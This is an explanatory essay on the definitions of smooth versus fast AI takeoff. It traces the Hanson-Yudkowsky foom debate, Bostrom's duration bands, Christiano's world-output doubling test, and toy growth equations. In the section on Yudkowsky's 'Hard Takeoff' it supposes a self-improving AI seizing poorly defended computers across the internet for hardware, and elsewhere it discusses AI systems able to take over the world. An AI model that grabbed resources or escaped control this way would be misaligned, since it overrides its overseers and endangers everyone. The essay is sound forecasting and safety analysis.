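# Defining Smooth AI Takeoff: The Shape of the Capability Curve or the Length of the Gap to Superintelligence

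## What takeoff means and what a definition of it can measure

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a stated starting level, such as human level, to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Forecasters have argued since at least 2008 about what takeoffs will look like, and much of the argument is about words. Writers call one sort of takeoff "slow", "soft", "smooth", "gradual" or "continuous" and its opposite "fast", "hard", "sharp" or "discontinuous", without agreeing on what separates the two. Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* in 2020 because people who argued for a "slow" or a "fast" takeoff kept using the terms in ways he had not expected.

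A hypothetical case illustrates the main disagreement. An AI company finishes a new model every month. Each model improves on the last by about as much as people would expect from earlier models, so no release stands out on a chart. In January, the newest model can do most of the work of the company's researchers. In June, five releases later, the newest model is far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

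Some forecasters would call this takeoff smooth because they use a shape definition. They look at the capability curve, a chosen measure of AI ability plotted against calendar time, and count a takeoff as smooth if the curve has no jump or abrupt change in course. This curve has neither. Others would object that five months passed between the first AI that transformed research and a superintelligence, which is hardly enough time to draft a law, let alone find out whether the new systems are safe. They use a gap definition, which classifies a takeoff by the calendar time between a named early milestone and superintelligence. By that standard, the takeoff was extremely short, and calling it "smooth" is misleadingly reassuring.

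### The milestones and the process between them

Takeoff is easy to confuse with timelines, which measure how long it will take from today to reach a given AI milestone. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), says that timelines concern when transformative AI arrives and takeoff speed concerns what happens afterwards. A commenter on the forum post *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* pointed out that one person can consistently expect an explosive takeoff next week while another expects a gradual one from 2150 to 2200. A fifty-year takeoff could also begin next week, or one lasting days could begin in 2150. Moving the whole capability curve a century later would add a hundred years to every timeline without changing the length of the takeoff.

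That independence holds only as a matter of logic. A forecaster may still have reasons to think that one sort of takeoff tends to come sooner, as the title of that post suggests. The commenter objected that "all else being equal" is hard to make sense of here, since any two futures with different takeoffs will also differ in many other ways.

The early milestone is often transformative AI, meaning AI that can profoundly change research or the economy but is not yet far more capable than humans. Holden Karnofsky originally defined the term by its effects, as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted most of the text of that RAND review, and researchers checked it. Forecasters often turn the definition into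 a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In takeoff debates, people often use the term in a weaker sense, for a system that *could* have such effects, whether or not anyone has put it to work yet.

"Human-level AI" is an even looser term. One common survey definition is a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. People casually call both human level, though a good deal of progress might lie between them.

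Writers also disagree about what counts as superintelligence, the other end of the gap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted by Barnett, defined strong superintelligence as an intellect vastly greater than all of contemporary humanity's combined. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 newsletter post, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) says the term now usually means AIs that can do approximately everything better than you can, which is a far lower bar. At one point in the same post, he also applies it to a system that can fully automate AI research, which is roughly where many other writers would start measuring the gap.

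Most people picture the process between the milestones as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Later writers have distinguished the process from the explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for any chain in which one AI system helps create the next, including chains that only multiply the speed of progress by a fixed amount and chains whose gains quickly fizzle out.

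It is therefore consistent to say that the loop is running but that no explosion has begun. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that some version of the loop already operates, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research, but that it would become a software-driven explosion only if it could sustain acceleration with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports a similar view from a group of 22 researchers in September 2026, some of them from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for self-improvement so fast that years of advances arrive in months or less, and they think it has not begun, though the newest systems are probably getting close to the turning point. *AI Researchers'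 Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the field as divided on whether such explosions are possible at all.

### Four choices behind any definition

Anyone who defines takeoff has to choose a quantity to plot, a starting point, an end point and an observer. People often leave some of these unstated, so two forecasters can disagree about "takeoff speed" while expecting the same events.

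A definition of takeoff has to specify what quantity it measures. One option is scores on tests of AI ability. Paul Christiano's well-known test uses world economic output, and Tobias Baumann, in a proposal that Barnett lists, uses the fraction of economic activity attributable to autonomous AI systems. These quantities can move at very different times, so capability could rise sharply while output barely changed. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag may be shorter for AI, but it won't necessarily be zero.

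Even something as narrow as AI's contribution to AI research involves more than one quantity. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computation on tasks already automated. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. Efficiency could therefore rise substantially while research as a whole had stopped accelerating. Tadepalli also notes that there is no agreed measure of research automation.

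The quantity chosen to measure takeoff can grow smoothly even through a revolution. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a chart of British GDP on which the Industrial Revolution is part of a smooth exponential. A chart of cotton spun by machine would presumably look different. The measure of time on the horizontal axis is also a choice. Baumann suggests that "time" might mean economic time, which adjusts for the rate of growth, or political time, which adjusts for the rate of social change. Five months in which society changes as much as it once did in a decade would be a long period in political time.

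**The start.** Bostrom measures takeoff from roughly human level. Others measure it from the first transformatively useful system, or from the point when AI multiplies the pace of AI research by two, or by ten. None of these is a sharply defined event. Baumann objects to thresholds like "human-level" because AI is likely to surpass people in some domains well before others, and the measurements so far support him. Sarma and colleagues cite a study that split general intelligence into ten domains and scored systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent, with highly uneven profiles and serious deficits in areas such as long-term memory. A system far above people in one domain and far below them in another has no particular date on which it became human-level. Mowshowitz notes that self-improvement has no exact start time either,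 but he still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest, with people increasingly out of the loop.

The standard end point of takeoff is superintelligence, though writers set different bars for it, as described above. Some prefer an earlier end point, the first AI systems that could take over the world if they worked together, because they think any response has to come before then. Others would put the end near the physical limits of intelligence.

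Together the two endpoints can matter more than the curve does. Suppose capability on some scale grows exponentially and doubles every $d$ months. Going from level $A$ to level $B$ then takes

$$d \times \log_2(B/A)$$

months. With a doubling every four months, a finishing line ten times above the start gives a takeoff of about 13 months. If someone else puts the finishing line a thousand times above the start, the takeoff lasts about 40 months. Both people are looking at the same perfectly smooth curve. A commenter on the forum post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* complained along these lines that one person's "slow" is more than ten years and another's is more than six months, and recommended dropping the adjectives in favour of a stated start, a stated end and a number.

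How smooth a takeoff looks can depend on who is observing it. A company's researchers see each internal model as it comes out of training, while the public sees only the models the company releases. Progress that looks like a month-by-month climb to the researchers could therefore look like a single leap to the public. Another commenter in that thread thought that words like "soft" and "gradual" suggest progress steady enough for normal people to track and control, even though the same events might look very abrupt to them.

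A recent case shows how much less outsiders can see than the laboratories. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so almost nobody outside can judge how convincing it is. Months earlier, Sarma and colleagues had warned that outsiders who infer the degree of automation from indirect signals would estimate it far less reliably than the laboratories.

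Observers also differ in what they expected. CeSIA describes continuity as a measure of surprise, which depends on what a person forecast. Two people with the same data but different forecasts could therefore disagree about whether a jump had occurred.

### Continuous curves that go almost straight up

In mathematics a function is continuous if sufficiently small changes in the input produce changes in the output as small as anyone cares to demand. Steepness doesn't come into it. Take the S-shaped logistic curve

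$$C(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kt}}$$

as a toy model of capability, with 1 as the ceiling. It climbs from 10 percent to 90 percent of the ceiling in about $4.4/k$ units of time. If $k$ is 4.4 per decade, the climb takes ten years, and if $k$ is 4.4 per day, it takes a day. Both curves are continuous everywhere. Both are even "smooth" in the mathematician's strict sense, because one can differentiate them as many times as one likes.

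In the strict mathematical sense, "continuous" excludes almost no takeoff. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*, a wiki page on the term, states that the word does not have its mathematical meaning in this debate, since one can model AI capability as a continuous function even in a hard takeoff. Data could not show whether progress is continuous in the strict sense, because any record of AI progress is a finite set of points, one for each model tested, and a continuous curve can pass through any such set, however steeply the last few points rise.

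People who say "continuous takeoff" therefore usually mean that progress stays roughly in line with what one would expect from past progress. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (Barnett, 2019) uses the word this way and adds that continuous doesn't necessarily mean slow. Some readers objected that "gradual" or "incremental" would be more accurate, but growth that starts gradually can still become very fast. In hyperbolic growth, capability is proportional to $1/(T-t)$ as time $t$ approaches some date $T$. The curve has no break before $T$, yet each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 16 months, the fifth takes one month and the tenth takes about a day. The introductory site AISafety.info makes a similar point about Christiano's "slow takeoff", which is continuous and ends in hyperbolic growth.

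CeSIA therefore puts speed and continuity on separate axes. A takeoff can be fast and continuous, with a growth rate that itself keeps rising, or slow and discontinuous, with sudden jumps scattered over a long period. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander illustrates the distinction with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, in that a point one millimetre away is never much higher or lower, but still dangerous to ski down.

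One open question is whether smooth takeoff is better defined by the shape of the capability curve or by the length of the gap to superintelligence. Barnett thought in 2019 that the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence mattered less than whether a single project would break away from the trend. The commenters who prefer gap definitions think the clock time matters most. The other open question is whether a sudden transition could happen inside AI companies even if their released models kept improving on schedule and every public chart stayed on trend.

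## 2008 to 2014: takeoff measured by the time from human level to superintelligence

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing, on a blog they shared, about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it ended up more powerful than everyone else. They called this "foom", and Yudkowsky also called it a "hard takeoff". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate they held in 2011. Neither man began with a definition, and some of what seemed to be disagreement about speed was about something else.

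### Three claims in one phrase

"Hard takeoff" combined three claims: the rise from unimpressive to overwhelming AI would be fast, it would happen inside a single project, and AI improving its own design would drive it. One can accept any of these claims and reject the others, as Hanson roughly did.

Hanson mainly argued against the idea that a single project could take off on its own. He imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and expands rapidly once it can dominate most industries. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying this. Engelbart wanted his group to use computer tools to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone.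 Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he saw no reason why a small team with an AI would be an exception.

Hanson still expected very fast growth. According to Barnett's survey, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he argued that machine intelligence could make world output double on a timescale of months. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* instead describes him as expecting a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, which is easy to misread as a forecast of slow change. The original exchange supports Barnett. In it, Yudkowsky complained that a self-improving AI wouldn't be "bound to one-month economic doubling times". An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so "slow" is a misleading label for this side of the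 debate.

The dispute is clearer in the motion for the 2011 rematch, where the two men debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. The motion didn't specify how fast the takeoff would be, so someone who expected superintelligence within a week, spread evenly across thousands of firms, would have had to vote with Hanson against it.

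A hard takeoff didn't depend on self-improvement either. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, called self-improvement the biggest and most interesting reason to expect one, but nowhere near the only reason. An AI that was improving itself slowly might get thousands of times more hardware by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or renting a bigger cluster. Computers might also already be fast enough for superhuman thought and lack only the right software. In either case, capability could leap without much recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky predicted discontinuities during a hard takeoff but didn't define a hard takeoff by them.

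Hanson and Yudkowsky measured the speed of takeoff over different periods. Hanson took the claim to be that an AI would go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. He guessed that this meant capability, measured as something like economic output, would grow by over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right. He pictured some number of years to bring the AI up to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, and more improvement after that. His scenario takes years if measured from when the AI is unimportant, but could take days if measured from the critical point.

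He was also fairly flexible about how short the time had to be. He once described "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades, but elsewhere wrote that his core argument would survive a foom that took two years. He reasoned that a two-gigahertz processor performs about $10^{15}$ sequential operations in a week and about $10^{19}$ in a century. He considered this a narrow range and saw no particular reason for a process running at computer speed to fall within it.

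Hanson answered that if the AI in a two-year foom was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky countered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard-of. They were now debating how long people would have to respond, which would soon become the basis of a definition. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* wrote that, to him, the term simply meant a foom without warning.

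### Bostrom's clock

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom dropped most of this vocabulary and defined takeoff by clock time. His clock runs from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, which has to outstrip all of humanity combined. Barnett's survey gives three bands:

- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

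Bostrom measured takeoff by its duration because he cared about how much time people would have to react. During a takeoff lasting decades, governments and other institutions could respond, and people could test each somewhat more powerful system before building the next, but days would be too short for either. In a fast takeoff, a project with a small lead might reach superintelligence before anyone could catch up, so Bostrom thought the single-project scenario was relevant mainly in that case.

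This definition classifies a takeoff by speed alone. How many projects take part and what drives the improvement, which had been bundled with speed, become separate questions. A two-year foom, which Yudkowsky was happy to defend as a hard takeoff, counts as moderate under this definition.

Bostrom's definition measures the time from human level to superintelligence, whether or not anyone notices that AI has reached human level. If a secret project takes two years to cross that gap, outsiders may have no time to react, as the exchange about security suggests. The gap is better read as an upper limit on the time to react after human level, since people can't react until they find out.

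### What drives the clock

Bostrom also offered an equation for how fast a system's intelligence $I$ rises:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$O$ is optimization power, roughly the skilled effort put into making the system more intelligent, and $R$ is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement, and doubling the difficulty halves it. This relationship is close to true by definition, so the interesting claims are those about $O$ and $R$.

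If $O$ and $R$ both stay constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. If the AI itself supplies the effort, so that $O$ grows in proportion to $I$ while $R$ stays constant, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If $R$ also falls as the system gets smarter, in proportion to $1/I$, then $dI/dt$ is proportional to $I^2$. Growth is then hyperbolic: each doubling takes less time than the last, and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date.

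*Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains why he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he didn't exclude a slow one. He thought optimization power would increase faster once the system passed a "crossover" point, beyond which much of the effort comes from the AI itself. He also thought recalcitrance was likely to decline.

Readers objected to both halves of that argument. One source of low recalcitrance was that a new human-level system could read very fast and would learn a great deal once its makers gave it access to the internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a system wouldn't have read most of the internet already, when it was less intelligent. Similarly, a project that could benefit from more cheap hardware would probably have bought it already. These gains also happen only once. Another commenter replied that systems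 below human level may be unable to use such resources, so a discrete jump comes when they can, but conceded that the jump would then need explaining.

The case for rising optimization power is hard to assess without numbers. People often put more effort into a project once it looks promising, but the project usually doesn't grow to rival the rest of the world. One commenter wanted to know roughly how much the effort would grow and where the crossover lay, which I think is fair. The equation describes a runaway takeoff well enough, but without estimates of $O$ and $R$ it gives no reason to expect one.

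### A smooth curve with a short gap

One case is simple enough to solve by hand. Take

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^2$$

with time in years and human level at $I = 1$. Dividing by $I^2$ and integrating gives the time needed to go from level $A$ to level $B$:

$$t = \frac{1}{A} - \frac{1}{B}$$

Going from a tenth of human level to human level takes $10 - 1 = 9$ years, and reaching a hundred times human level takes another $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$ years.

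By comparison, an exponential that also takes nine years for its first tenfold rise would take another 18 years for the next hundredfold rise, because every tenfold rise takes the same time.

| Level (human = 1) | Year reached if $dI/dt = I^2$ | Year reached on the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 18 |
| 100 | 9.99 | 27 |

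Neither curve has a jump or a corner over this range, and both reach human level in year nine. The exponential then takes 18 years to reach a hundred times human level, while the other curve takes about one. The curve with the shorter gap looks less alarming early on. In year five it has reached only 0.2, while the exponential is already at about 0.36.

So a curve without a break does not determine the length of the gap. The runaway curve can fall in any of Bostrom's three bands, depending on its scale. As written, it gives a moderate takeoff. Multiplying the right-hand side of its equation by 100 cuts the rise from 1 to 100 to about three and a half days, which is fast, while dividing it by 50 stretches the rise to about 50 years, which is slow.

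In the same example, raising the bar for superintelligence from 100 to 1,000 adds nine years to the gap on the exponential but only about three days on the other curve. Starting the clock at half of human level instead of human level roughly doubles the gap on that second curve, from 0.99 years to 1.99. If growth does accelerate like this, people should argue about the definition of human level, because the definition of superintelligence hardly affects the length of the gap.

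### What the toy equation assumes

The largest assumption is that intelligence is a single number that can meaningfully be multiplied by a hundred. Bostrom does not define intelligence in a way that allows this. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that modelling an intelligence explosion requires a way to measure intelligence. When someone proposed using productivity instead, another reader doubted that today's economic measures would mean much after superintelligence arrived.

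The choice of scale affects the two kinds of definition differently. Suppose someone plots $-1/I$ instead of $I$. This is a legitimate scale in the sense that smarter systems still score higher. The runaway curve from the example is now a straight line that rises by one unit every year, and nothing about it looks explosive. The dates don't move, however. The system that counted as human-level still arrives in year nine, and its hundredfold successor still arrives 0.99 years later. Judgments about acceleration depend on how one scores intelligence, while the gap depends only on being able to recognise the two milestones. (A true jump would survive a continuous rescaling too, so this doesn't help with every shape definition.)

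The equation also lets the AI's own intelligence set the pace of research from start to finish, which is odd at a tenth of human level, when people would be doing nearly all the research. In Bostrom's account, the feedback becomes strong only after the crossover. The equation also has no ceiling on intelligence and leaves out the wait for factories to make chips and for experiments that take a fixed time to run. Its result reaches infinity in year ten, which no physical system will do.

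Hanson thought this sort of mathematics was misleading from the start. A model of two things that speed each other up can accelerate to infinity if it leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns. He argued that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, yet growth is usually still exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum discussion, gives an example of diminishing returns. If a program runs at 25 percent of the best possible efficiency, a programmer can double its efficiency only twice. One participant called the use of schematic differential equations "horrifically bad".

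In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compared a bond that pays a fixed return with one whose returns buy more bonds. The first grows linearly, while the second grows exponentially because its output feeds back into the process that produces it. He thought a self-improving AI would either peter out or "go foom", meaning improve explosively, because a soft takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. But he didn't believe anyone could calculate the path, since real progress would include jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and recursive self-improvement would amplify even small irregularities.

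A commenter asked how Yudkowsky could say that takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months if he couldn't make quantitative predictions. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. He claimed that timescales comfortable for humans are a small part of the possible range.

The size of the gap depends on the model. Let $dI/dt$ be proportional to $I^p$, and fix the first tenfold rise at nine years as before. Going from 1 to 100 then takes about 26 years if $p$ is 0.9, 18 years if it is 1, 13 years if it is 1.1, just under four years if it is 1.5, and 0.99 years if it is 2. The gap shrinks steadily as $p$ rises, with no sudden drop between soft and hard takeoff. Another objection in the same thread was that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's equation could take any value,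 so no particular value separates fast from slow.

I don't think this refutes Yudkowsky, because the result depends heavily on fixing the first nine years. His commenter argued that AI will progress on a human timescale at first, since humans will be doing the improving. Yudkowsky could accept that and still expect the rule to change abruptly once AI can do AI theory as well as researchers can. In that case, we could infer little about the later years from the early ones. In simulations from 2023 onwards, modelers try to estimate the inputs instead of choosing an exponent by hand.

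### Objections to counting in years

Some people think calendar time is the wrong measure, even when both milestones are fixed. In *Redefining Fast Takeoff* (2019), Kovařík accepts that we care about takeoff speed because we want time to influence the outcome, but considers what happens if people get more done in each year. Suppose the first human-level AIs are simulated humans who share humanity's values and run very fast. The transition to superintelligence might take only a few days and still be fully under control, because they could do a great deal of careful work in that time. In a less exotic version, automation makes every computer scientist a hundred times as effective.

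Kovařík therefore proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful AI alignment work humanity can do between the two milestones. Alignment work aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If researchers became a hundred times as effective, a takeoff of 0.99 years would contain 99 years of work at the earlier pace. By this measure, it could be slower than a 50-year takeoff in which researchers worked at the earlier pace.

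However, the tools that speed up alignment work would probably also speed up the work of making AI more capable. If both go a hundred times faster, the gap shrinks to a hundredth of its length and contains as much alignment work as before. The tools help only if they speed up alignment work more than capability work, or if the gap doesn't shrink in proportion. Kovařík's measure at least highlights that difference, which clock time leaves out.

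The work done in a period is much harder to measure than clock time. Kovařík suggests counting AI safety papers, or adding up the part of world output that comes from humans, but calls both examples anecdotal. A commenter argued that nobody can predict how much work a given period will contain, because people often surprise themselves with what they can do in a crisis, as wartime production in the Second World War showed. The commenter added that nobody knows how much work alignment requires either, so we would simply want more clock time.

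Baumann's *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* still measures takeoff by its duration, but in "economic time" instead of calendar time. The world economy doubles about every 20 years, so one economic year is the time the economy takes to grow by about 3.5 percent. A takeoff during which the economy quadruples lasts 40 economic years, however many calendar years it takes. If output doubled every month, as in the forecast Yudkowsky argued against, a calendar year would contain 240 economic years. The unit doesn't work if the economy shrinks or stops growing.

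"Political time" does the same for changes in the relative power of people, institutions and values. Baumann thought a takeoff might well be fast in calendar time but much slower in economic or political time. He also warned that economic and political time could diverge, because political change might lag behind a sudden acceleration in growth.

That possible lag is the best argument for keeping the ordinary clock. If a legislature takes a year to pass a law, it may get only one chance to pass it in 240 economic years. Adjusted time is more informative about people and institutions that speed up along with everything else, but Bostrom used the ordinary clock largely because of governments, which may not speed up.

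### No single moment of human level

Baumann's objection to "human-level" thresholds, that AI overtakes people in some domains well before others, also affects when a takeoff measured from human level begins. By the time a system is at least as good as humans at *every* intellectual task, it will be far better at most of them and will have only just caught up on its weakest. He concluded that AI would reach human level near the end of the transition rather than the start. A commenter on the chapter guide, starting from Bostrom's position, similarly argued that if the quality of an AI's reasoning rises to human level when it already has a machine's other advantages, the system is superintelligent immediately.

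The length of takeoff depends on which ability must reach human level to start the clock, and the growth curves don't determine that choice. Suppose that ability in coding and ability in long-term memory each double every year, that coding reaches human level eight years before memory does, and that the system counts as superintelligent when both are a hundred times human level. Takeoff lasts about 14.6 years if the clock starts with coding. If it starts with memory, takeoff lasts about 6.6 years, and coding is already at 256 times human level when it begins.

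Baumann proposed measuring how long autonomous AI systems take to go from contributing 10 percent of the world economy to contributing 90 percent, which avoids having to identify the moment AI reaches human level. To see whether the change was accelerating, one could compare the time from 10 to 50 percent with the time from 50 to 90. This works whether powerful AI is one system or millions. The measure mixes up what AI can do with what people use it for, so Baumann suggested that if capable systems sat undeployed, one could ask what share of the economy they *could* take over.

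A later report from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, uses a starting point of this second kind. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Its author thought this earlier period, when AI is below human level but already has a huge impact, mattered more to the disagreement about takeoff than the period Bostrom timed. Neither measure requires a date for human-level AI, but both stop short of superintelligence, so they leave open how long it would take to get from AI that could do every job people did in 2020 to AI that far surpasses us.

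## 2018 to 2021: takeoff measured by world output, and the first use of "smooth"

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that people who disagreed about takeoff mostly disagreed about what would happen before anyone built superintelligent AI, rather than what it would do once built. He expected weaker AI systems to have transformed the world by then. People who expected a fast takeoff pictured a world that still looked a lot like 2018, except that someone was about to gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

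### Four years before one

Christiano proposed a test of the disagreement based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. Takeoff is slow in his sense if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Similarly, he wrote, output would double over eight years before it doubled within two. He thought output was a good indicator of the other effects of powerful AI, including large military advantages.

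One reader first thought Christiano's test was true by definition, because if output doubles in one year and was growing before that, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending on the same day. The test can fail only if it requires the four-year interval to end before the one-year interval starts, and the reader concluded that Christiano meant this.

Christiano's case for a slow takeoff rests on two premises. The first is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so it usually arrives earlier. The second is that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would have nearly as large an effect on growth and military strength. If both are true, the world will already be changing very fast when the most powerful systems arrive. He expected AI that could produce growth of, say, 50 percent a year to come before AI that could produce 100 percent,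 probably with years between them rather than months or decades. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth would go from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between.

He answered most of the arguments for expecting a leap by saying that a less capable AI would come first. He thought a worse AI would already be improving itself, only more slowly, before recursive self-improvement could cause a leap, and that someone would have trained a worse model before scaling up a trained model could cause one. He conceded that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to the historical pattern.

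Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Our brains are only about three times as large as theirs, yet chimpanzees are hopeless at technology. If the last AI before the incredibly powerful one resembled a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless and takeoff would probably be fast. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will optimize even their weaker AI systems for usefulness.

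### The test in numbers

Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year for a long time, then accelerates over four years, and in the next year doubles in one year for the first time. Whether this takeoff is slow depends on how much output grew during those four years.

| Path | Growth in years one to four | Output multiplied by | Slow takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early acceleration | 12, 18, 27, 40 percent | 2.35 | Yes |
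| Late acceleration | 3, 3, 10, 30 percent | 1.52 | No |
| Sudden break | 3, 3, 3, 90 percent | 2.08 | Yes |

The late acceleration fails because

$$1.03 \times 1.03 \times 1.10 \times 1.30 \approx 1.52$$

which is well short of 2. But it has no break in it. From year two onwards, the growth rate roughly triples every year, from 3 to 10 to 30 to 100 percent. The path with a sudden break passes, although growth leaps from 3 percent to 90 percent from one year to the next. If the test measured only smoothness, these two results would be the other way round.

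The companion condition shows the role of duration more clearly. On the early-acceleration path, the first two-year doubling begins about a quarter of the way through year three. Output rises by only 67 percent over the eight years before that, so the path fails the companion condition even though it passes the main test. To pass both, the economy would have had to grow by more than 6 percent a year for nearly six years before year one.

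Requiring an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling is the same as running the curve at double speed and requiring a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. The early acceleration therefore counts as slow at its original speed and fast at double speed, although its shape is the same. Christiano's test requires both a certain shape, with the gentler doubling first, and a minimum duration of four full years for that doubling.

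A takeoff can meet that minimum, and so be slow in Christiano's sense, even if people have less than two years of obviously strange growth in which to respond. For example, if growth goes straight from 3 percent to 50 percent a year, the higher rate has to last only a little over a year and a half before the first one-year doubling begins. The test also doesn't specify how soon after that doubling superintelligence arrives.

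### "Smooth" and "sharp" in the comments

Christiano posted a summary of his essay on the forum LessWrong, where some readers objected to the name "slow takeoff". One wrote that it evoked science fiction in which human-level robots have existed for decades, if not centuries. Christiano was describing a few years in which the world would change so quickly that people could easily mishandle it.

Raymond Arnold, who helped run the forum, said he had usually heard "slow takeoff" used with a vague implication that existing institutions would cope. He found Christiano's framing more useful and drew a graph of it. One reader later called the graph the best summary of what they had learned from the discussion. Arnold still thought recursive self-improvement ought to change the shape of the curve, even if it didn't cause a jump.

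Another commenter asked where the change would come from, since by the time an AI can work out that it should design better chips for itself, people will already be optimizing chips as hard as they can, with help from slightly less general systems. Arnold answered that it would come from combining three abilities: pursuing goals in general, learning whatever turns out to be useful, and designing AI. He thought a system with all three would be different from an economy that was merely speeding up. If the ability to design AI came without the other two, he expected progress to look more like many organisations building things at an accelerating pace. Christiano expected future systems to learn faster and learn more complex things, but he didn't see why these abilities should arrive all at once rather than improve gradually.

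In this exchange Arnold suggested that "smooth" and "sharp" would be better words than "slow" and "fast" for what separated Christiano from his opponents. In a sharp takeoff, the shape of the curve changes at some point. (He was still asking people to stop saying "slow" six years later, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*.)

He couldn't see a strong difference between capability that rises along a hyperbola, shaped like a hockey stick, and capability that jumps, so he asked Christiano whether there was much of one.

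If the curve is world output, there is a difference, and Christiano's test detects it. If output follows the hyperbolic curve from earlier, $1/(T-t)$, annual growth starting ten years before $T$ is 11, 13, 14, 17, 20, 25, 33, 50 and then 100 percent. Output triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the hyperbola passes the test easily. It also triples in the eight years before the first two-year doubling. A jump from 3 percent growth to a one-year doubling fails the test. Near the end of the hyperbola, though, the doublings come so quickly that they may well feel like a jump to someone living through them. Arnold was also asking about capability, which need not follow the same curve as output.

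### Months between human level and the singularity

Arnold had been using "takeoff" for something closer to Bostrom's interval. He measured from the first AI that could do everything people can do, or at least could pursue goals in general and design AI, to an AI that was overwhelmingly better at all of it. Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, replied that he expected months, not years, between AI "better than human at everything" and a singularity. A singularity is not quite the same end point as superintelligence, but almost anyone would consider this gap short.

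Christiano doubted that the interval was particularly relevant. If nobody had solved alignment, he expected everyone to be dead before either event happened, so the time between them could not affect strategy. This argument is much weaker if people are still alive and in control when AI passes them at everything, because they would then have a few months to decide what to do next. Arnold said the remark changed his picture of the disagreement considerably. He had taken "crazy things are happening" to mean that the world would be hard to predict, and hadn't realised that it included most people being dead.

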